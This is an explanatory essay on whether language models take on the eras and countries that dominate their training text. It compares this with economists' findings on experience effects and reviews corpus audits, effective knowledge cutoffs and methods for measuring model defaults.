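# Do language models inherit the era and geography that dominate their training text?

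## What are experience effects, and what would the same thing be in a language model?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it gets nearly all its information about the world from text that people have written. This training text overrepresents some years (era skew) and some countries (geographic skew). If a model learns mostly from text about calm, low-inflation years in one rich country, its assumptions about prices, politics and technology might lean toward those conditions, even when a question is about somewhere else or the present day.

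Economists have found that people who live through an economic event respond to it differently from people who are fully informed about it but did not live through it. *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise* (Malmendier, 2021) defines this difference as an experience effect. People who lived through the event act as if the outcomes they experienced were unusually likely to happen again. The comparison with language models is useful, but it doesn't hold in several respects.

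### The human finding

"Depression babies" are Americans who grew up in the 1930s and, by reputation, stayed out of the stock market for the rest of their lives. That reputation is hard to test on their generation alone, because it differed from others in so many other ways. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) therefore studied all generations together, using data from 1960 to 2007 from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a survey of what American households own. People who had lived through low stock returns said they were less willing to take financial risk. They were also less likely to own stocks, put a smaller share of their money into them if they did, and were more pessimistic about future returns.

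To get a number for "what someone has lived through", Malmendier and Nagel took a weighted average of the yearly returns since that person's birth. The weight on the return from k years ago is proportional to (age − k)^λ. Written out so that the weights add up to one:

weight on the year k years ago = (age − k)^λ ÷ [1^λ + 2^λ + … + (age − 1)^λ]

The exponent λ (lambda) controls how quickly the weight on a year shrinks as it gets further in the past. With λ = 0, every year of life counts equally. With λ = 1, the weights fall in a straight line from last year back to zero at birth, and a larger λ makes them fall faster. A negative λ would give childhood the most weight. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ from the data and got values between 1.1 and 1.9, so recent years count for more, but events from decades ago still have some effect.

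The 2008 stock market crash illustrates the calculation for two people in 2009, one aged 30 and one aged 60, with λ set to 1 for simplicity. For the 30-year-old, the weight on 2008 is 29 divided by the sum of the numbers from 1 to 29, which is 29/435, or 6.7%. For the 60-year-old, it is 59/1,770, or 3.3%. American stocks returned about −36% after inflation in 2008, about 44 percentage points below their long-run average of 8.2%. Multiplying that shortfall by each weight shows that the crash lowered the younger person's experienced return by about 3 points and the older person's by about 1.5. Malmendier and Nagel give the same figures in their summary of *Depression Babies*. They estimate that the crash should cut stock ownership by about 6 points among 30-year-olds, from a base of only about 20%, and by about 3 points among 60-year-olds. The effect wears off slowly. They put the younger person's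 weight on 2008 at 3.8% at age 40 and 1.7% at age 60.

The portfolios of the people in the survey show less clearly what they believed. Someone who avoids stocks after a crash may expect low returns or may have come to dislike risk. Inflation surveys avoid this ambiguity because people state their expectations directly. *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2016) uses 57 years of answers to the Michigan Survey of Consumers, in which Americans say how much they think prices will rise.

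*Learning from Inflation Experiences* assumes that each person estimates the average inflation rate and how long inflation tends to stay away from that average. Each quarter, the person revises both estimates in response to the latest surprise. The September 2012 version, which has the same main estimates as the published article, sets the strength of each revision at θ/age, with age in quarters, and estimates θ (theta) at 3.044. A 30-year-old, who is 120 quarters old, therefore revises by about 2.5% of a surprise, and a 60-year-old by half as much. The formula is similar to the one in the stock market study, with θ roughly equal to λ + 1, so the inflation result implies weights that fade a little faster than in that study.

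Malmendier and Nagel did not assume that people ignore everything before their birth, or everything in the newspapers. In their equation, a person's stated expectation is a mixture:

stated expectation = β × forecast from own lifetime + (1 − β) × forecast common to everyone

The common part can include professional forecasts, news coverage or the whole historical record. It is the same for people of all ages in a given quarter, so the analysis can remove it and use only the differences between age groups. If everyone learned from the same history in the same way, β would be zero. The estimate is 0.672, so when two people's lifetime forecasts differ by one percentage point, their stated expectations differ by about two-thirds of a point.

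Whether older or younger people expect more inflation depends on what they have lived through, which is some of the best evidence that age itself does not cause the difference. Around 1980, Americans under 40 expected more inflation than those over 60, by almost 3 points at the peak, because the 1970s made up so much of their lives. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, found the reverse in February 2021, before any large surprise in the price data, when the typical respondent over 60 expected 4.0% inflation and the typical respondent under 40 expected 3.0%. The gap widened to nearly 2 points by the middle of the year and had almost disappeared by 2024, after the younger group had also lived through high inflation.

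Expertise does not remove the effect either. *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, 2017) found it in the votes and inflation projections of the officials who set American interest rates, who have as much information about inflation as anyone. Place matters as well as time. Malmendier gives the example of Henry Wallich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve who grew up in Berlin during the hyperinflation of 1923 and whose 27 dissenting votes are still the record. The evidence from immigrants to the United States is less anecdotal. Those from high-inflation countries are more likely to buy a home, which many people regard as protection against rising prices, even though they now face the same housing market as everyone else.

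### How a language model comes to expect anything

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the larger. The model receives passages from a very large corpus and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After trillions of such steps, the result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

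Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, instructions and ratings of its answers. This step uses far less text than pretraining, but the text is carefully chosen and can greatly change how the model responds. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, pretrained its open model OLMo 2 on a large general web corpus, then on a smaller, higher-quality mix, before post-training it.

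A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data includes little or no text. Its default is the answer it gives when a question leaves the time or place open. For example, "How much do prices usually go up in a year?" doesn't specify a year or a country, but any numerical answer requires assumptions about both. A prior is more general than a default. It is what a model expects before it gets evidence about the case at hand. Researchers can measure priors through defaults and the probabilities a model assigns to different answers.

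### The hypothesis

Pretraining gives a reason to expect something like an experience effect. A model does best at predicting text when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose that a passage could come from any of several eras. The best prediction is then a mixture:

P(answer | question) = sum over eras of P(era | question) × P(answer | era)

When the question gives no clue to the era, P(era | question) depends on how much text of that kind each era supplied. The hypothesis, then, is that a model's unprompted expectation resembles an average of past conditions, weighted by the amount of text from each period. The same hypothesis applies to geography, with countries in place of eras.

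Here is a toy case with invented numbers. Let 70% of the relevant text come from an era of 2% inflation, 20% from an era of 4% and 10% from an era of 8%. The implied expectation is

0.70 × 2% + 0.20 × 4% + 0.10 × 8% = 1.4% + 0.8% + 0.8% = 3.0%

The 3.0% is the average over the model's full distribution of answers. A model that always gives its most probable answer would reply "2%", since that is the most common figure in the text, and the reply would not reflect the 4% and 8% eras. An experiment that records one answer can therefore give a different result from one that records probabilities, even for the same model.

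A plain average describes the human case surprisingly well. In the January 2012 draft of *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, Malmendier and Nagel also tried a model in which people simply take a weighted average of the inflation they have lived through. It explained the differences between age groups about as well as the fuller model did, with a β of 0.711.

The mechanism also doesn't require psychology, because even a simple equation's forecasts can reflect the years that dominate its data. Stevanović examined why standard statistical forecasts missed the American inflation of 2021, which averaged 6.93%, and traced the failure mainly to the estimation data, most of which came from the calm period between the mid-1980s and 2020. A simple forecasting equation estimated on the full sample predicted a flat rate of about 3.5%. The same equation estimated only on data from 1973 to 1980 came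 much closer to the actual rate. It is less clear whether the dominant years in a language model's training text affect its predictions in the same way, since it is a far more flexible predictor and can treat different periods differently.

### Three things that look alike

A model could underestimate inflation for at least three reasons, and a single wrong answer usually does not show which one caused the error.

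A model may lack information about events after its training cutoff. For example, a model with a cutoff in December 2020 has no data on inflation in 2021. This gap would exist even if the training text covered every past year in perfect proportion, and supplying the missing figures fills it.

Or the model may have learned the figures and still answer as if other conditions held. For example, it might give the correct inflation rate for 2021 when asked directly, but allow 2% for rising prices when asked to draw up a household budget with no date mentioned. The geographic version would be applying an American tax rule to a question from Kenya. In such cases the model has the information but doesn't use it by default, so naming the date or the country may be enough to fix the answer.

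The third possibility is that the model has inherited a prior, meaning a general expectation about how economies behave. To test for this, one could describe an imaginary country, give its inflation for the last three years, and ask how likely inflation is to exceed 5% within a decade. A missing fact or an unstated date can't explain a skewed answer, but a prior could make the answer too low if most of the training text described decades of low inflation.

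The inherited prior is the closest match to experience effects in people. The central bankers whom Malmendier, Nagel and Yan studied knew the inflation record and what year it was, but their own experiences still affected their forecasts. A model that merely lacks recent news does not show an experience effect.

### Where the analogy is weak

Living through an event affects people more than reading about it, but language models learn only from text. Malmendier's explanation of this difference draws on brain science, including the finding that strong emotion makes events easier to remember. Nothing in next-word prediction obviously corresponds to that, so the amount of text has to serve as an imperfect substitute for experience.

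Models also have no birth year. The formula for people gives zero weight to anything before birth, which makes generations disagree. A modern corpus contains text about the 1920s, the 1970s and ancient Rome. The weight each period gets depends on what people wrote, what survived and what developers collected, and there is no reason to expect it to follow a curve like (age − k)^λ.

A document can describe a period far from the date it was written. A history of the oil shocks written in 2015 counts as text from 2015 but describes the 1970s. In the toy corpus, suppose that one-fifth of the text from the 2% era is about the 8% era. The shares by subject become 56%, 20% and 24%, and the implied expectation rises from 3.0% to about 3.8%. Counting documents by publication date would miss this shift. The later history also differs in content from a 1974 newspaper, because its author knew what happened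 afterwards.

People also write more about crises than about calm periods. Stevanović shows that the *Wall Street Journal*'s attention to inflation stayed flat through the first four months of 2021 and then rose sharply after the May price release. If the 8% era in the toy corpus attracted twice as much writing, its share would rise from 10% to about 18%, and the implied expectation would rise to about 3.5%. A corpus from mostly calm years could therefore make a model too gloomy, rather than complacent, if the bad years fill enough pages.

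Probably the most serious difference is that a model can draw on different eras depending on context, while a person cannot choose to forecast as someone with another childhood. In the mixture equation, P(era | question) changes with every clue in the question. A prompt that mentions fuel queues and wage controls might shift the toy weights to 10%, 20% and 70%, and the implied expectation to 6.6%. The corpus average applies only when a question has no such clues, and most real questions contain some.

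Finally, the amount of text does not fully determine a model's assumptions. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted the years in OLMo 2's training text. The most frequent year in the first stage of pretraining was 2008, but when they prompted the models at that stage to write about the current year, the answers averaged 2015 or 2016. After the first step of post-training, the answer was 2023. This is one narrow question, and an average of years doesn't mean much. Still, the results are a reason not to infer a model's assumptions directly from frequencies in its training text, and they show that a small amount of later training can overwrite a default.

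### What would tell the hypothesis apart from its rivals

If the text shapes the expectation, changing the text should change the expectation by a roughly predictable amount. Moving a tenth of the toy corpus from the 2% era to the 8% era should raise the implied figure from 3.0% to 3.6%. Researchers can now attempt a similar test with time-restricted models, which learn only from text published before a chosen date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a yearly series of these models, with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

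Such a series can also distinguish an inherited average from a tendency to repeat the latest news. If text from a new year of 8% inflation is added to the toy corpus and makes up 5% of the enlarged corpus, the estimate of a model that inherited the average would rise from 3.0% to 3.25%, while that of a model that repeats the latest figure would jump to 8%.

Post-training is another rival explanation. Assistants may sound cautious or optimistic about the economy because the people who wrote and rated their example answers preferred that tone. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant would test this. A skew already present in the base model must come from pretraining, and one that appears only afterwards needs a different explanation.

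Experience effects in people are specific to a domain, which suggests another test for language models. Malmendier and Nagel found that people's experience of stock returns predicted their investment in stocks but not bonds, and vice versa. If training text works the same way, more text about high inflation should raise a model's inflation forecasts but have little effect on its views about unemployment, whereas general pessimism from post-training would affect both.

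Central banks such as the Federal Reserve aim for 2% inflation, so a model that answers "2%" might be repeating the target instead of averaging past inflation rates. This makes inflation a less clear test than quantities without an official target, such as stock returns or house prices.

The nearest equivalent to Malmendier and Nagel's method would give identical evidence to models with different histories. It would take two base models of the same size and design, one trained on text up to a calm year and the other on text up to a year just after a long inflation, show both the same data from an imaginary country, and ask each for a forecast. A gap between the forecasts would be the counterpart of a β above zero. If the forecasts agree, and the models differ only when the question leaves the date open, then the training period has only supplied a default. Stevanović instead asked a single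 model to play older and younger economists, and *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) had a model answer a household survey in character. Such role-play tests how well a model imitates people who have histories.

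## Which years and countries dominate the training text?

The toy corpus assigned 70%, 20% and 10% of its text to three eras. Nobody can determine those shares exactly for a real corpus. Researchers can estimate the share of text in each language fairly well. Identifying the country is harder, because most web addresses don't indicate one, and identifying when the text was written is harder still.

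Nearly all the public measurements start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has published regular snapshots of the web since 2008. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) report that a typical snapshot contains two to three billion web addresses, and list GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM among the models whose web text comes from Common Crawl. Developers filter the snapshots heavily before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, describes a first round of filtering that cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. FineWeb, a widely studied product of such filtering, is Hugging Face's English corpus of over 15 trillion tokens. Its companion, FineWeb-2, covers other languages.

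### The share of English

*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) counted 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 together. FineWeb-2, the non-English part, supplies about 5 billion of them according to *EngGPT2* (2026), so English makes up roughly 84%. English has a smaller share of the web itself. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put it at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish second at 6.0%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts documents and the other counts sites, and FineWeb includes an extra year of crawls. Developers can raise the English share further by filtering, as the Olmo 3 pipeline does when it discards every web page that a language classifier doesn't recognise as English.

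The languages in the remaining text aren't represented in proportion to their number of speakers either. *Apertus* (2025) reports that Russian has the largest share of documents in FineWeb-2 (13.3%), followed by Mandarin (12.7%) and German (9.4%). Czech (1.4%) has more documents than Standard Arabic (1.3%). Mandarin makes up just under 2% of the two corpora combined, and Standard Arabic about 0.2%.

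### The share of each country

An English page could come from Ohio, Lagos or Delhi. The simplest clue is the ending of the web address, such as .de for Germany. Common Crawl publishes the share of pages with each kind of ending:

| Ending of the address | 2015 | 2019 | 2026 (to March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 76.5% | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| European | 4.7% | 28.0% | 29.7% |
| Asian | 0.8% | 6.6% | 8.9% |
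| South American | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| North American | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| African | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The North American row counts national endings such as .ca and .us, so it misses most American sites, which use .com. The .com category is the largest, but it can't be assigned to a country because anyone in the world can register a .com address, though W3Techs found English on 67.5% of .com sites in June 2026.

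Al Ghussin and colleagues used the whole address instead. They built a table of 1.3 million address patterns, each with the region that the evidence best supports, and used only the address's ending where no pattern matched. The method still gave no region to 74% of documents. British English was the largest labelled group, with 1.33 billion documents. It almost certainly ranked first because British sites often use .uk, so the method can place them, while it leaves many American pages unlabelled. The ranking is therefore not good evidence that Britain wrote more of the corpus than the United States. The labels are also rough. Among those that the method rated most reliable, only 41% matched the region declared in the page's own code.

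The method is more informative about the places with the least text. There were 546 Chichewa documents from Malawi. Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed some language-and-region groups by topic, and in a third of these, more than half of the documents came from a single website. What a model learns about a small country could therefore depend heavily on one publisher. Sampling can also make a region seem absent, as in an earlier version of the analysis, which used a small sample of the English text and showed nothing for the Caribbean. The full corpus did include text from there.

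A page may discuss a country other than the one it comes from. Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, estimated that 18.7% of documents contain a street address or map coordinates, so explicit locations can place only a minority of pages. For image captions, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, counted the countries mentioned in five large collections. A country's share of mentions correlated with its share of world economic output, at 0.78 on average. The United States came first in four collections and Iceland in the fifth, so a single collection can have an unusual skew. These patterns may not hold for longer text.

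In 2021 Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a corpus that Google built from a single web snapshot taken in April 2019. According to Ilyankou and colleagues, Dodge's team found many patents, pages from US military sites and machine-generated text, and showed that the filters had disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), which audits six corpora for American English, puts C4 at 156 billion tokens, about 1% of the size of FineWeb. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from two newer corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2.

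### Three dates for one document

Suppose a magazine published an article in 2015 about the 1973 oil embargo, and Common Crawl fetched it in 2024. Its crawl date is 2024, its publication date is 2015, and the date it describes is 1973. If the crawler fetches it again in 2025, the corpus may contain the article twice, under two crawl dates.

The date a document was crawled limits how recent a model's knowledge can be. The publication date determines what the author knew and took for granted, and the period described determines which economic or political conditions appear in the text. Any default assumptions a model inherits from its training text would depend mainly on the publication date and the period described, but corpora reliably record only the crawl date.

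FineWeb's snapshots run from mid-2013 to mid-2025. *TiC-LM* (2025) sorts 2.9 trillion tokens of English web text into 114 monthly portions from May 2013 to July 2024. Both datasets group pages by crawl date. Developers tend to lose publication dates when they convert web pages to plain text. TiC-LM and Olmo 3 both use a program called Resiliparse for this conversion, and *CORTEX* (2026) reports that it does not reliably extract publication dates.

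The years a text mentions give some idea of the dates it describes, but they are weak evidence of when it was written. In the Wikipedia copies that *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) examined, fewer than 2.5% of documents mentioned the year the copy was collected.

FineWeb's crawl dates show that all of its text was online at some point after mid-2013. People presumably wrote most of it after the web became common in the 1990s, but the crawl dates can't show how much comes from 2005 and how much from 2020.

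Crawl dates are still informative. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each crawl year of three corpora and tested every model on every year. They measured the penalty for a mismatch as

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on year s. The penalty grew steadily with the distance between the years, and was larger when an older model faced newer text than the other way round. If old pages had swamped every snapshot, the crawl year would have made little difference.

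Part of this drift comes from the crawler rather than from changes in what people write. Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest yearly change in 2017, when Common Crawl began to collect from many more sites. The share of pages with European domain endings also rose, from 4.7% in 2015 to 28.0% in 2019, as the table above shows. A comparison of models trained on 2014 and 2020 crawls is therefore also, to some extent, a comparison of different countries, although an English-only filter should reduce the problem.

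Machine-written pages make training text even harder to date. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on two of the corpora and found a sharp rise in detected AI text after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A page that a chatbot wrote in 2025 has a recent crawl date and publication date, but it may repeat assumptions from the older text the chatbot was trained on.

### Why old text stays in new corpora

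New snapshots add less new text than their size suggests. The May 2026 snapshot contained 2.16 billion pages, but only 668 million (31%) had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. Paris and colleagues modelled the crawls of 2020 to 2025 as repeated draws from a changing population of websites. In the best-fitting model, about 40% of domains form a permanent core that every crawl revisits. The model is idealised, and domains in the core can still publish new pages.

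Common Crawl compares exact fingerprints of page content between snapshots and finds very little overlap, which is some evidence that most of the content in each snapshot is new. But a fingerprint changes if a single character does, so a ten-year-old article with a new footer would count as new content.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) searched several training corpora and found many copies that deduplication, the removal of repeated text, had missed. In C4, for example, two documents differed only in spaces and line breaks. RefinedWeb, another filtered corpus, excludes Wikipedia's own site but still contains copies of its articles from other sites. Stricter deduplication can also remove useful text. TiC-LM removes duplicates only within each month, because doing so across months could delete an updated page in which a few key facts had changed.

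### Effective cutoffs

Cheng and colleagues also measured how these leftovers affect a model. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. On every version, they measured each model's perplexity, a score of how badly the model predicts a text. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, since the model has learned that month's versions best.

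The RedPajama models' training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their effective cutoff was in mid-2019. This is because more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023, mostly from old web crawls. These older versions often appeared several times, while the 2023 copy typically appeared once. A user who relied on the stated date could easily get an outdated version of a page.

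A model's effective cutoff for a source is the period from which its training text has the most versions of that source, whereas its stated cutoff is when the text ends. A model with an effective cutoff in 2019 may therefore still contain later information. Publishers rarely rewrite news articles every month, and when Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with *New York Times* articles, on models whose web data ended in 2020, the effective and stated cutoffs agreed. The lag seems to be a problem mainly for facts on pages that people keep revising, such as office-holders, prices and laws.

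Later work has focused on when models' knowledge ends, and finds errors in both directions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's training data may cover events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, partly because developers collect some post-training data later. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on dated events and looks for when their answers get worse. Answers from xAI's Grok-4 got worse in late 2024, which matches the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to find it, since Grok-4 gave November 2023 when asked.

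### Filters and late additions

Quality filters remove most of what the crawler collects, and they remove some kinds of text more than others. A filter that favours educational writing keeps encyclopaedias and course notes but drops much casual conversation, and countries differ in how much of each they put online. The effect on dates is less clear. Thomas and colleagues found that average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another filtered corpus, hardly changed from one crawl year to the next, so the filters don't seem to explain the drift over time.

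Developers also change the mixture during training. OLMo 2, for example, received a smaller, higher-quality mix at the end of pretraining. A count over the whole corpus gives such a mix little weight, although it comes last in training. Developers may also repeat sources they value, and repetition can outweigh a great deal of ordinary web text. The Pile, an older corpus, included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it had a sharp effective cutoff in that month. When Cheng and colleagues tested versions trained on a deduplicated Pile, the effective cutoff for Wikipedia knowledge moved earlier.

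### What developers do not publish

All these figures describe open corpora. The leading developers do not publish their training mixtures, and Cheng and colleagues attribute such secrecy to competition. For the main commercial models, outsiders don't know how much of the text is in English, how much comes from licensed books and newspapers, how much was generated by other models, how often each source is repeated, or what goes into the last stage of pretraining.

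Open corpora are a reasonable guide to the web portion of the training text, since most developers probably start from similar crawls, but they are a worse guide to the rest. For example, Common Crawl has removed *New York Times* articles from its recent snapshots and stopped collecting them. A developer with a licence for newspaper archives could therefore have decades of dated reporting that FineWeb lacks, which would considerably change the balance of eras. Researchers who don't know the mixture have to infer it from a model's answers, and many different mixtures could produce the same answers.

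## How can an inherited default be told apart from other causes?

When a model gives the American answer to a question that mentions no country, the cause could be the pretraining text, post-training, a reasonable guess about who is asking, or the way the researcher phrased the question. Five main research designs help to separate these causes. They appear below in order from the weakest evidence about the training text to the strongest. The stronger designs also tend to require more resources. Anyone can put open questions to a commercial model, but the strongest design requires pretraining several models from scratch, and researchers have mostly done that with small models.

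### Questions that leave the time or place open

The researcher asks a question whose correct answer depends on an unstated country or year, such as "What is the emergency number?", and records which country or year the model's answer fits. Even the tense the model uses for a dated event can be a clue to the year it assumes.

Some answers will match the dominant country by luck, partly because countries share laws and standards. The researcher therefore subtracts a baseline:

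excess-default score = observed rate of the dominant country's answer − rate expected if every country's answer were equally likely

In an invented example, 20 English questions each have a correct answer for five countries, and the United States is the dominant one. On 12 questions the American answer is unique, so picking a country at random would produce it 20% of the time. On the other 8, one other country shares the American answer, which raises the chance to 40%. The expected rate is (12 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.4) ÷ 20 = 0.28. If the model gives the American answer to 13 of the 20 questions, the observed rate is 0.65 and the score is the difference, 0.37.

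That figure depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose half the people who ask such questions are American and the rest are split equally among the other four countries. A model that matched its answers to its likely users would give the American answer 55% of the time, and the excess would shrink to 0.10.

Replies that list several answers can also inflate the score. Suppose a model always gives the answers of three countries picked at random from the five. If the researcher counts every reply that includes the American answer, the observed rate is 72% and the score is 0.44, although the model has no preference for the United States. This matters in practice because Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, count replies this way and found that post-trained models list more answers than base models.

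Even careful measurement of a default does little to identify its origin, because pretraining, post-training and hidden instructions from the company that runs the model could all produce the same score.

### Comparing answers with surveys

Here the researcher asks the model questions that people in several countries or years have already answered, and measures how close its answers are to each group's. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the World Values Survey, which has kept most of its questions consistent over seven waves since 1981. The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions.

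A question can show which period a model's default answers reflect only if opinion on it has changed over time. *ChronoCulture* (2026) includes one such question from France, on whether people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. The most common answer was "agree" in 2010 and "disagree" in 2020. But the prompt names the country and the period, so it tests what a model knows about past opinion. Finding the model's default would require asking the same question without naming either.

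A close match between a model's answers and a population's is weak evidence about the cause. A model's answers could resemble those of people in France in 2010 because it was trained on a lot of French text from that time, or because the people who rated its answers in post-training held similar views. The match could also be a side effect of noise. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) averaged base models' answers over every possible order of the options and found that each option was about equally likely. Such answers will look closest to those of whichever population is most evenly divided, regardless of what the model was trained on.

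### Comparing answers with the training text

If the corpus is public, researchers can check whether a model's answers follow its contents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for three families of models. They sampled each training set and scored its position on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare:

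position = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting + opposing documents)

They then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers per statement across many phrasings. The correlation between positions in the data and positions in the answers averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

This comparison links answers to text more directly than a survey can, but each correlation rests on only eight points. The pretraining corpora also resembled one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably have matched another model's corpus nearly as well as its own. A common cause, such as the views of people who write a lot of English online, could shape both the web text and the post-training examples. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association and don't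 claim that changing the data would change the answers. Undated documents make the comparison even harder for eras.

Counting works better for checking whether a particular text was in the corpus. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus for 14-word passages from the statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. They found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released in 2023 or later. The most recent matching document was a statement from November 2022, about a year before the model's documented cutoff.

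For closed corpora, researchers sometimes use membership scores instead, which treat a text as part of the training data if the model predicts it unusually well. Arunkumar and colleagues compared these scores with their exact counts. The scores mainly tracked era and document type, and within a single year and type they did not separate the documents found in the training data from the others. Anyone using them to estimate which years the training text covers most could therefore mistake a change in the Fed's writing style for a change in the training text.

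### Comparing a model before and after post-training

A researcher can put the same questions to a base model and to the assistant built from it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses this comparison to study partisan leanings in Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. The assistant starts out as an exact copy of the base model, so any real difference between them must come from post-training.

Base models answer questions erratically, which can hide a skew they already have and make it seem to appear in post-training. Ceron and colleagues, for example, got only weak signals from their base models. Mor-Lan and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the base and post-trained versions the same three worked examples on neutral subjects such as arithmetic, which showed the base models what an answer should look like.

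Cross-tuning gives different base models the same post-training data, and the same base model different post-training data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used it to study cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgement. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same post-training data, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining. This may not be true of every default, since one step of post-training changed the year OLMo 2 assumed it was.

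This kind of comparison can trace a default to pretraining as a whole, but it can't show which documents were responsible or whether their number mattered more than their position at the end of training.

### Training matched models on different text

The most conclusive way to test whether training text causes a default is to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text, ask them the same questions, and see whether their answers differ as predicted. Two families of models come close to this. ChronoGPT has 26 versions, whose training text ends in successive years from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT has 12, from 2013 to 2024.

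Comparing models with different training cutoffs still leaves some doubt about the cause, because a later cutoff can also bring more text and a different mix of websites and countries. Two models trained on identical text can differ by chance, so a steady trend across many cutoffs is better evidence than a gap between two models. A model whose training text ends in 2011 also lacks later facts, whether or not its general expectations differ. A cleaner experiment would keep the amount of text and the final date fixed and change only the share from each era or country.

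### What can distort the answers

None of these designs works if the answers are artefacts of the test. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions. Respondents must choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10.

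Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test and found that 10 had instructed the model to pick one of the options. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for only 76% of the propositions. In a sample of the invalid answers, 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides.

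They then asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts instead. On about a third of the propositions, the usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement, and it never changed the other way. This suggests that the multiple-choice format makes agreement more likely, so a default that appears only under forced choice is poor evidence of what users would see.

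Small changes in wording also changed the results. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). According to Röttger and colleagues, differences like this were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. They recommend testing models in the settings where people use them, trying many phrasings, and limiting any conclusion to the setting tested. The models they tested date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent.

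The order of the answer options can make a model appear to hold a political position that it doesn't have. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) calculated the score of a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree". Such a model scores zero on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks distinctly authoritarian. To correct for this, they average the results from four arrangements, which reverse the options, their labels, both or neither. A model that responds only to position then scores at the centre.

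After this correction, a score near the centre is ambiguous, because the model may be moderate or may not be responding to the content at all. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, leaned in a consistent political direction no more often than chance. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) shuffled the answer options for 43 models and got largely consistent answers from all but the smallest, which also had about 1 billion parameters. ChronoGPT and DatedGPT have only about 1.5 and 1.3 billion, so the strongest research design currently depends on models whose answers are among the hardest to interpret.

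Many experiments, including those of Debevc's team, record the probability a model assigns to each option instead of its written reply. However, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models often give a different answer in writing from the option they assign the highest probability.

#### The language of the question

French text comes largely from French-speaking countries, so a model's answers in French may reflect opinion there, but a difference between languages is not enough to show geographic skew. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five swapped places on an axis when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, although some of those pairs were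 already nearly tied in English.

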